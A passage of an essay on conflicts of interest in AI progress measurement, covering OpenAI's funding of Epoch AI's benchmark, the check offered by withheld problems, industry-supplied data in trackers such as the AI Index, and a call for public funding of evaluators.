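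Epoch AI apologised for not being more open and said that its agreement had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier. It also said that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems. A spoken promise is poor protection, and the 50 withheld solutions provide a better check, because a model that had memorised the other solutions should do noticeably worse on those 50 problems. But a score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so the check would catch only large differences.

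Epoch AI's later conduct counts in its favour, because it published a result that made its client OpenAI's announcement look inflated. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. It noted that OpenAI might have got its higher score by using a different version, more computing power or a different selection of problems.

Mainstream trackers face a similar complaint, that they depend on the industry they describe. The AI Index relies on industry for much of its economic data, and the OECD's incident monitor relies on it for its models. Benaich also uses AI companies' own figures. The 2026 launch essay cites Anthropic's internal estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's measured research on models in August, up from under 1% in February. It also reports the robotics company Skild's own test of its robots.

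Agreement between an industry-fed tracker and an EA-funded group is less reassuring than it looks, because these two weaknesses may not cancel each other out. AI companies benefit when investors believe that progress is fast, and a funder that worries about powerful AI has reason to support research into fast progress. Neither has much incentive to pay for evidence that AI has stalled. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the progress they describe has been real.

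Public funding would help, particularly for evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Governments should consider the proposal seriously, but a company that expects to be evaluated should not decide the terms.
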